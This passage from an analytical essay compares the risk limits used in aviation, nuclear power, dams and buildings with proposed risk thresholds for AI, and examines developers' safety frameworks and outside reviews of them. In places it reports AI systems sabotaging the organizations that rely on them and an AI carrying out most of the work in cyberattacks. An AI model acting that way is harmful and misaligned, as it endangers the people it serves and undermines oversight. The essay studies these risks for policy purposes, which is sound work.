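Rushby asks how the levels relate to failure rates. Each class of failure has a limit on how often it may happen, but the software objectives all concern whether the program is correct, and it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures. One answer, which Rushby credits to Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, is that the extra work raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. If an assessor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance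 that a program is imperfect, and that an imperfect one would fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000, the probability of failure on a given demand is at most 1 in 10 million.

That solution isn't available for a language model, because nobody could reasonably believe one to be perfect. The level system also transfers poorly. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, observes that careful development works for ordinary software because a program's design determines what it does. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, but not what it will learn. A developer could follow every rule for writing and reviewing the training code and still produce a model that gives dangerous advice.

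### Reactors, buildings and rockets

Nuclear regulators set failure targets per reactor-year. The US guideline for core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, is at most one event per 10,000 reactor-years. For a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, the guideline is one per 100,000 reactor-years.

These limits stand in for health goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986. Plant accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. At the time, that risk was about one in 2,000 a year, so a plant could add up to one in 2 million a year. A plant exactly at the limit for large releases meets this goal if a large release has at most a 5% chance of killing a given nearby resident. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer.

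Nuclear regulators have a chance constraint at each of three stages: damage to the reactor, escape of radioactive material, and death. The earlier stages are easier to analyze because they depend mostly on the plant, while deaths also depend on the wind and on how quickly people evacuate. An AI regulator could similarly set separate limits on dangerous outputs, on those that get past the safeguards, and on the resulting harm.

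The worldwide record is worse than the American guideline. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted fuel in five reactors over roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Most of the world's reactors never had to meet that guideline, so this doesn't show that American plants break it. But three of the five reactors melted down at Fukushima after a single tsunami disabled their backup power, the kind of shared cause that makes calculated risks too low.

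The American Society of Civil Engineers sets targets for buildings in its ASCE 7 standard. The targets depend on what the building is for and how it would fail. The table gives the highest annual probability of failure for three types of building, excluding failures caused by earthquakes, tsunamis and extraordinary events such as explosions.

| How the structure fails | Storage shed | House or office | Hospital |
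|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually, without spreading | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Suddenly, or spreading widely | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Suddenly and spreading widely | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 10 million |

A beam that sags before it breaks gives people time to leave or repair it, so a higher failure rate is acceptable. Christiano's distinction between low and high stakes rests on a similar idea, that a failure matters less if someone can correct it before it does much damage.

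Few structural engineers calculate these probabilities for an ordinary building. The committee that writes the standard sets safety factors intended to meet the targets, and engineers apply them. A floor might have to support 1.2 times its own weight plus 1.6 times the expected weight of people and furniture. Compliance is easy to check, but the method works only because engineers know a great deal about how steel and concrete behave under load. Nobody yet has a similar factor for turning a language model's test score into a safe level of use.

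Rocket launches are an exception to the general preference for chance constraints. The FAA, which also licenses commercial launches, limits the expected number of public casualties to 0.0001 per launch. This is a limit on expected cost, measured in casualties. The FAA also limits the risk to any individual to one in a million. It requires protection against high-consequence accidents too, which an operator can provide by showing that a failure would cause no more than 0.001 casualties on average. That average assumes the rocket has failed, so the operator can't meet the limit by arguing that failure is unlikely.

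### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed limit gives an operator no reason to do better once it has met the limit. British safety law deals with this by adding a duty to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, set out a framework in 1988 for nuclear power stations and later extended it to other hazards. It uses an individual's risk of death per year:

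- Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, the risk is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances.
- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable, and regulators don't usually ask for more.
- Between these limits, it is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

Workers have a looser limit partly because they are paid for the job and have some choice about taking it, while neighbors may get little in return.

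The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner who died when an unsupported stretch of tunnel collapsed. The court held that an employer may omit a precaution only if it proves that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

ALARP therefore uses expected cost within the limits, but weights it in favor of safety. System B's large errors cost an average of $1 million a year, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify spending up to $1 million a year to eliminate them. If ALARP applied, the operator would also have to pay for a safeguard costing $1.5 million a year, and perhaps one costing $3 million. The Health and Safety Executive has no fixed multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, which leaves room for argument. But the standard tightens automatically when someone invents a cheaper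 safeguard. This seems especially useful for AI, where a limit set this year could soon be far looser than what developers can achieve.

The British limits protect each person separately and don't depend on how many people are exposed. If a million people each faced a risk of 1 in 10,000, about 100 of them would die every year, and all 100 might die in one accident. (Regulators in some fields use F–N curves, which plot how often an activity causes N or more deaths, to limit such accidents.)

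### Does the comparison with AI hold?

In February 2025, specialists from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed this question with AI developers, researchers and officials at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants saw two main obstacles to setting similar limits for the most advanced AI. These systems are new and constantly changing, with little data on past incidents, and they have so many uses that their risks are hard to estimate.

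To set aviation's one-in-a-billion target, regulators needed an accident rate, the share of accidents that systems caused, and a rough count of the ways a system could cause one. An AI developer has no long record of catastrophes and couldn't say whether a chatbot has a hundred ways to cause one or a million. Rushby adds that airliners are all fundamentally alike and that major design changes come 10 to 20 years apart, so lessons from one generation apply to the next. But AI developers often replace their main models within months.

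Deliberate misuse is another important difference. The FAA's analysis covers gusts, lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage, which aviation handles through separate security rules. A public AI model's ordinary users include people who want it to do harm.

Khlaaf mainly criticizes researchers who borrow methods from hardware engineering. In one such method, failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the parts of a machine, how each can fail and what would happen next. The method relies on measured rates of random failure in the parts, but a model's failures come mostly from what it learned, and no list of parts would reveal them. Khlaaf also argues that it is hard to set a tolerable risk for machine learning because its failures are new and unpredictable and can't be quantified as those of control systems have been. This argument is now too pessimistic about common failures,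 since OpenAI predicted many failure rates to within a factor of two by replaying real conversations. It still holds for the rare, severe failures for which aviation sets its strictest limits.

Nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it, as some participants at the summit noted, so a limit for AI need not wait for a long record. But AI developers will find it harder to show that they have met their target, because nuclear engineers could use well-understood physics to calculate how a reactor would behave, and could list the pumps and valves that had to work.

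These fields' procedure for setting targets can still apply to AI, even if their numbers can't. Each field specifies what to count, which losses belong in which class, how often each class may occur and what evidence is sufficient. Khlaaf's proposal starts by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general, and Khlaaf thinks it would be a mistake to evaluate a general-purpose model for every conceivable task before approving it for one. A refund agent with a $200 limit has a manageable list of possible failures, unlike the model it runs on.

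Khlaaf (2025) argues in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have replaced established safety methods with vague alternatives, which lowers the standard for military uses in particular. On this view, AI in a safety-critical role must meet the risk limits that already apply to that role, even if the old methods don't fit AI. If nobody can show that a model meets the limit for controlling a reactor, it shouldn't control one. This seems right where an established limit exists, but it offers little guidance for a chatbot that gives medical advice to millions of people, since no earlier machine did that job.

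Aviation also has ways to handle risks that no one can calculate. The FAA exempts some emergency-evacuation equipment from the usual probability limits because evacuations vary too much for anyone to estimate the probabilities. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. When a new system has too little data to validate its safety analysis, the manufacturer should add an extra safety margin, which it may later reduce if experience in service justifies it. An AI developer could likewise start with tight caps on what an agent may spend or change, and loosen them as evidence accumulates.

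The ban on single failures may be the easiest rule to apply to AI, because it doesn't require a failure rate. If one wrong output from B can send a $10 million payment, and losses of that size count as catastrophic, B would break the rule whatever its error rate. For B to comply, its operator would have to put a separate check between the model and the bank, and show that whatever causes the model to err won't also cause the check to fail.

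## How much risk may AI impose on society as a whole?

Most of the targets in the last section limit the risk from one aircraft, reactor or building. A government also has to consider how these risks add up. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a one in 100,000 chance per year of killing somebody through a technical failure. The maker should expect one death a century if it sells 1,000 of these cars and 100 a year if it sells 10 million.

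Even the expected number of deaths does not distinguish one large accident from many small ones. Suppose one technology kills 1,000 people at once every 1,000 years on average, and another kills one person every year. Both cause an average of one death a year, so in a country of a million people each person's annual risk is one in a million either way. The philosopher Orri Stefansson asks whether the single large accident is worse. Austria held two days of national mourning after 155 people died in a train accident at Kaprun, but few would call the 552 deaths on its roads in 2010 a catastrophe.

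Regulators call the chance of accidents that kill many people societal risk, and they usually show it with an F–N curve.

### Reading an F–N curve

An F–N curve plots the yearly frequency of accidents in which an activity kills N or more people. It is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the measure of damage, so an analyst draws it by adding up accident frequencies, starting with the deadliest accident. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so each step along them is a tenfold change.

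Suppose an AI system that controls a chemical plant could cause three kinds of accident. The first kills a single person once in 2,000 years, the second kills 10 people once in 20,000 years, and the third kills 1,000 people once in 2 million years. The table compares this system's F–N curve with two possible limits.

| Deaths (N) | Yearly chance of N or more deaths | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
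|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The system stays within the first limit at every point. It breaks the second by a factor of five at 10 deaths and by a factor of 500 at 1,000 deaths. Both limits have the form

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵏ

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of N or more deaths and C is the frequency allowed for one or more. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with a slope of −k. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people may happen a tenth as often, so large and small accidents can contribute equally to the expected number of deaths. Engineers therefore call this slope risk-neutral. With a slope of −2, the larger accident may happen only a hundredth as often, so the limit is averse to large accidents.

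### Two limits in use

The last column of the table shows the Dutch limit for a single industrial site, such as a chemical plant, with C = 0.001 and a slope of −2. According to TU Delft, the authorities can let a site exceed this limit if they give reasons, and they have to justify the risk even from a site that stays below it.

The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) cover 360 dams and dikes in the western United States. Their limit has a slope of −1 in the middle and is flat at both ends:

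| Deaths if the dam fails | Highest yearly chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million |

The bureau plots the chance of failure against the likely deaths. Its chart isn't strictly an F–N curve, which would show the chance of an accident killing at least a given number of people. The bureau uses the line as a guide to where spending on safety is justified, and lets engineers argue for exceptions in either direction.

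The line stops falling at 1,000 deaths because the bureau judges that reducing the risk further would cost too much for too little benefit. That is reasonable for a bureau with a fixed budget and many riskier dams to repair. It would be a poor rule for AI because the worst accidents people fear from AI are much larger. At a probability of one in a million a year, a dam failure that would kill 1,000 people causes an average of 0.001 deaths a year, while an AI catastrophe that would kill 800 million causes an average of 800.

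### Should large accidents count for more?

Surveys give little support to the usual argument for a slope steeper than −1, which is that the public minds one large accident more than many small ones. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 results from studies that asked people to make risky choices about other people's lives. People tended to accept the risk of a larger accident in 13 of them and to avoid it in three. The other three were mixed.

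The wording of the question can reverse the answer. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people were asked to imagine a disease that threatens 600 people. When the choice was between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die, 78% took the gamble. When the same options were worded in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. These studies all use hypothetical scenarios, and most involve fewer than 1,000 deaths.

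It can even be better for people to die together than separately. Rheinberger and Treich cite the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must fly, knowing that one of four planes is defective. Each person has the same chance of survival however the family divides itself among the planes, but if they all take one plane, hardly anyone risks being left to grieve.

Regulators disagree about how much extra weight to give large accidents and how much risk to allow. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, Britain's Health and Safety Executive told inspectors of chemical sites to rely on the expected number of deaths because research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra weight. The Dutch give large accidents extra weight at industrial sites but, according to *How safe is safe enough?*, count every death equally in cost-benefit analyses of flood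 defences. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* finds that regulators' upper limits differ by a factor of more than 100.

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) objects to F–N limits of any slope. Whether a system meets such a limit depends only on the point where its curve comes closest to the line. Suppose the limit allows accidents that kill N or more people at most 1/N times a year. A system that kills exactly 10 people once every ten years just meets it and averages one death a year. A system whose curve follows the line up to 1,000 deaths also just meets it, but averages about 7.5 deaths a year.

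Whether systems pass can also depend on how we group them. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, add a second system that kills 100 people once in a century, which also just meets the limit of 1/N. If we judge the two systems together and double the limit, they reach only 55% of the doubled limit. The pair would therefore pass even if each system exceeded its own limit by 50%. Evans and Verlander would instead minimize average harm, using a scale that can give large accidents extra weight if people want it to.

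The case for a steep slope looks weak for accidents that kill tens or hundreds of people, but stronger for disasters that a society might not recover from. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, compares 200 certain deaths with a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths. The expected toll is the same, but Sunstein argues that losing two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. After 200 million deaths, there might be nobody able to care for the injured and rebuild, as the rest of society can after 200 deaths.

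### Limits proposed for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do. A risk threshold might require that a system not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points.

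Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, because they directly limit the risks society cares about and make it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after it has seen the results. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

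For example, suppose a government allows a model to add at most one biological attack per 10,000 years. Suppose also that analysts estimate that 20 people a year would try to use the model for an attack, and that a model able to guide a novice through certain laboratory steps would raise each person's chance of success by one in 1,000. Such a model would add one attack every 50 years, which is 200 times the limit. The ability to guide a novice through those steps then becomes the capability threshold, and any model that has it needs safeguards that stop at least 99.5% of attempts. If 200 people a year would try, the safeguards would have to stop at least 99.95%.

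The level of the limit is a separate decision. Koessler and colleagues say it depends on how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, doesn't give definitive probabilities either. It recommends matching the likelihood of each outcome to its severity and leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. Its list of intolerable risks includes large-scale discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so an F–N curve, which counts only deaths, could cover just part of it.

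The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested a limit on the yearly chance of human extinction. This is a chance constraint on a single outcome, so it needs neither a slope nor a price for extinction. The time period matters a great deal. For example, an arbitrary limit of one in 10,000 a year would allow about a 1% chance of extinction over a century.

### How large do forecasters think the risk is?

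The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives two sets of estimates for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people. One comes from a panel of experts in May and June 2026, and the other is the median forecast of four leading AI models in September.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
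| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The four models' own forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute also cites a 25% estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. That estimate is more than ten times the panel's figure for 2050 and refers to a worse outcome.

The AI models' forecast for the next 12 months is a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe, or one in 10,000. In a world of about 8 billion people, that means at least 80,000 expected deaths. The probability is 100 times the Bureau of Reclamation's strictest limit for a dam. Spread evenly over the years to 2050, the experts' 2% is about one in 1,200 a year, roughly 800 times that limit, and the models' 6% is about one in 400 a year, roughly 2,500 times the limit.

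The comparison is partly unfair to AI, because the forecasts cover all AI systems and the limit applies to one dam. If each of the bureau's 360 dams and dikes had a one in a million chance of failing each year, the yearly chance that at least one failed would be about one in 2,800. But the comparison is also much too lenient, because no dam could kill 800 million people. If the sloping part of the bureau's line continued to that number of deaths, it would allow such a catastrophe about once in 800 billion years, and nobody could show that any technology meets that limit.

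AI therefore fails the standards of dam safety whether we use the panel's estimate or the models' estimate. The disagreement matters more to a government weighing the risk against the benefits of AI, since a tenfold difference in risk changes how much benefit would justify taking that risk.

It is hard to know whose forecasts to believe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, an AI model matched superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction) on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. But we can score forecasters only on settled questions, and no one has a record of predicting catastrophes on this scale.

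### Building an estimate from scenarios

Unlike a bare forecast, a scenario risk model shows the assumptions behind its result, because it breaks a path to harm into steps and estimates each one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks for this. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and the arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Each node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes that feed into it.

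They illustrate the approach with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Suppose, in a small network with invented numbers, that AI writes 30% of phishing messages, and that 5% of those succeed, compared with 2% of the ones people write. The overall success rate is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 2%, or 2.9%. If AI's share rises to 80%, the success rate rises to 4.4%. The network can also estimate how likely it is that AI wrote a message that succeeded, which is 52% at the original share. Investigators' findings about real attacks can therefore be used to correct the estimates.

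Risk estimates need frequent updates. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organizations in a month, while still directing much of the operation. By November, Anthropic had reported a state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. An estimate that assumed close human direction would have been out of date within the year.

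Some of the same researchers brought together 22 experts to discuss what these models still lack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the field has no agreed state of the art. The older methods, from the nuclear and aerospace industries, break an accident down into smaller events, such as the failure of particular parts, and combine their probabilities. This assumes that engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is often impossible for a general-purpose AI. Bayesian networks become hard to compute as they grow, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for them.

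Small errors in each step can compound into a large one. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the result is typically uncertain by a factor of about 12. If the errors all lean the same way, perhaps because one group of experts supplied every number, the result could be wrong by a factor of 243.

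This uncertainty makes it difficult to compare an estimate with a limit. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 a year and the best estimate is one in 50,000. If that estimate could be off by a factor of 12 either way, the true risk could be anywhere from one in 600,000 to about one in 4,200. The system might be well within the limit or exceed it by more than a factor of two. A safety margin of the kind Raman and colleagues recommend would require a best estimate of about one in 120,000.

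Even so, a scenario model can show which step contributes most to the uncertainty and which safeguard reduces the risk most. Insurers may also provide estimates. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

### Sharing one limit among many developers

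Suppose a government decides that AI as a whole may have at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing some disaster, and sets the same limit for each developer. If ten developers each use their whole allowance, the total risk is about one in 1,000 per year, ten times what the government intended.

One solution is to start from the total. A Dutch committee on flood defences proposed a national limit on the expected number of deaths a year plus three standard deviations, a measure of how much the toll varies between years. TU Delft shows how to turn this into a limit for each site. With a slope of −2, and if sites fail independently, the allowance for each is approximately

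C = (national limit / 3)² / number of sites

If the national limit is three deaths and there are 1,000 sites, each site's allowance is C = 0.001, the Dutch limit for industrial sites. If the number of sites doubles, each site's allowance halves.

AI systems may not fail independently, since developers use similar methods and data. If ten systems always fail together, each accident kills ten times as many people, so a limit with a slope of −2 allows it only a hundredth as often. Each system would then be allowed to fail a hundredth as often as a system deployed alone, instead of a tenth as often. Extinction is an exception because ten systems failing together can't kill more people than one system that causes extinction. By the union bound, giving each system a tenth of the allowed extinction risk keeps the total within the limit, however the failures are related.

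Somebody also has to add up each company's share of the risk. The Bureau of Reclamation assesses each dam separately and doesn't total the risk to a city where two dammed rivers meet. Nearly everyone is similarly exposed to several AI systems at once. Equal shares would also give a company a reason to split in two, since each half would get its own share. Dividing the total risk in proportion to use would avoid this, but a rarely used model could still help somebody build a weapon.

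### Who should set the limit?

People accept much higher risks when they choose them and benefit from them. TU Delft gives a yearly risk of death of about one in 100 for mountain climbers, but one in a million for people who live near a factory and gain nothing from it. The committee behind these figures assumed that accident statistics reveal what society accepts, which is doubtful because people also put up with risks that they don't know about or can't change. But it seems right that imposed risks need stricter limits. Someone who dies in an AI-assisted attack may never have used AI, so a limit on catastrophes should be near the strict end.

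A developer's owners and customers receive much of the benefit from its models, while a catastrophe could kill anyone, which is a good reason not to let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds, but consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define them. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also worried that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They agreed that thresholds need a justification, but not on what would count as one.

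Different people should estimate the risk and choose the limit. Experts can judge whether a model makes an attack more likely, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths other people should risk in return for better software. An elected government has a better claim to make that choice for its own citizens. Its claim is weaker for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. If the United States set the limit alone, about 96% of the people at risk would live in other countries.

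## What do AI developers' frameworks and the law treat as acceptable?

The main company policies and laws on advanced AI don't state a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Some define how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and most specify what a developer must do when a model reaches a certain level of ability. None uses CVaR, but their wording implies a risk measure, usually a version of expected cost or a chance constraint with no numerical limit.

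### Limits on what a model can do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and all three rely on capability thresholds.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing ways of causing such harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create entirely new ones. OpenAI then requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. The framework defines severity fairly precisely, but it doesn't specify what probability of harm would be low enough.

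The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines several thresholds by whether a model's help to attackers would result in additional expected harm at a severe scale. Taken literally, this limits the expected value of the harm that the model adds. But the framework gives no figure for "severe", and in practice evaluators test what the model can do.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, which concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit. The other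 two thresholds cover models that could sabotage the organizations that rely on them and models that could automate research.

Developers use capability thresholds largely because estimates of risk are unreliable, which is the reason Koessler and colleagues gave. A company can test before release whether a model can explain how to make a toxin. To estimate the probability of an attack, it would also have to know how many people will attempt one and how effective the police will be at stopping them.

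Even a capability threshold is hard to specify in advance. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a buffer so that tests would give a warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. Anthropic removed the fixed buffer in 2024 because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to show how large it should be. The current policy says Anthropic still can't specify in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

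Some tests do produce a numerical score. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report on the models it had in mid-July. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a test in which models try to diagnose technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. Its strongest internal model scored 62.8%, while Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

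Such a score measures ability, so it doesn't change with exposure. In the last section's example of a model that helps novices with laboratory work, the safeguards had to be much stricter when there were ten times as many would-be attackers, although the capability threshold stayed the same. If a company set its safeguards when a model crossed the threshold and didn't revise them as use grew, the risk would grow too.

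Stuart Russell, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's 2024 *AI Safety Index*, criticized the companies' safety work more broadly. He said none of it provided any quantitative guarantee of safety, and he doubted that current methods of building AI could provide one. That doubt, like Khlaaf's argument, seems too strong for common failures but fair for the catastrophic risks these frameworks cover.

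### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to keep to a limit on capability. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible cause.

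Doubling the speed of AI progress means making two years' progress in one. If ordinary progress is equivalent to using nine times as much computing power each year, doubled progress is equivalent to using 81 times as much. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that the threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not its researchers' productivity. It revised the threshold again in July, so that progress at a constant rate doesn't count even if it would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

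METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's two findings are consistent because the threshold is meant as an early warning. They also show that a capability threshold can be only loosely connected to the risk it stands for.

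Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that no threshold covers. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But the original purpose of these frameworks was to agree on a response in advance, because a company about to release a product will easily find reasons why a threshold shouldn't apply. A company loses much of the benefit of agreeing in advance if it redefines a threshold as its models approach it.

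### What a "strong argument" has to show

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls required at each level of capability. Anthropic came to see these lists as too rigid, and the current policy instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. It sets out, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use.

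For the first weapons threshold, Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This is a chance constraint on the increase in risk:

P(catastrophe with the model) − P(catastrophe without it) ≤ δ

The policy gives no value for δ, and "significantly" could also refer to a relative increase. Suppose a small team has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a model doubles it. The relative increase is large, but the absolute increase is only one in a million. Across 1,000 such teams, the model adds about one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Because the policy is worded in terms of users and teams, a developer could call the increase insignificant for each team and still add a large risk in total.

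For models that can automate research, the argument must cover every user or team, including those backed by the most powerful states, and malicious employees, including the chief executive. This combines a worst-case bound with a chance constraint, because the developer must consider the most dangerous of these people, however unlikely they are to attack, and show that the model doesn't make them significantly more likely to succeed.

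The sabotage threshold requires an argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe. The word "irreversibly" matters because people can still correct sabotage that they find in time, as in Christiano's low-stakes situations.

An argument can include evidence that no fixed test would have covered, and a developer can revise it when the evidence changes. But someone has to judge whether the argument is strong enough. Anthropic's policy says that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and that outside bodies should ideally decide.

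Such a disagreement arose over Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, the first under the new policy, which argued that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Anthropic and METR may not mean the same thing by "very low". If Anthropic had claimed a probability below one in 10,000, METR could at least have said which step in the calculation was wrong and by how much.

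Outside reviewers also depend on the company for access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions. For the November review of automated research, METR had extensive other data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. The additional data is an improvement because a reviewer who sees only the company's argument can check its logic but not its facts.

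### Absolute and marginal risk

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. That promise covered absolute risk, meaning all the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to meeting the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

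Anthropic's policy allows the company to consider marginal risk, which is the risk its systems add to what others already pose, on the grounds that society's risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is one in 10,000 without AI, and any one of ten similar models would raise it to one in 1,000. Attackers need only one model, so the other nine add no further risk. Withdrawing one model would therefore make no difference while the others remained available. Withdrawing all ten would return the risk to one in 10,000. A limit on marginal risk would let all ten developers continue, but they could meet a limit on total risk only by acting together.

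The choice of baseline also matters. If each new model may add 20% to the risk posed by the models before it, ten releases could multiply the risk by more than six. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons partly avoids this problem because later models can't change its baseline. The threshold depends on whether a team could do without an expert it would have needed if the best AI models were still those of 2023.

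The policy has other protections against misuse of the marginal argument. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the Risk Report. In such cases, the report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation.

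Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. These promises would restore something like the old commitment, but they depend on knowing what rivals are doing, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it often won't have enough information about them.

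OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say so publicly, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Marginal risk is the right measure of the difference one company's decision makes. It can't show whether the result is acceptable to the people exposed, because they face the total risk. A regulator with authority over all ten developers in the example would have no reason to use marginal risk, which is a good argument for having such a regulator.

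### How Anthropic states its risk levels

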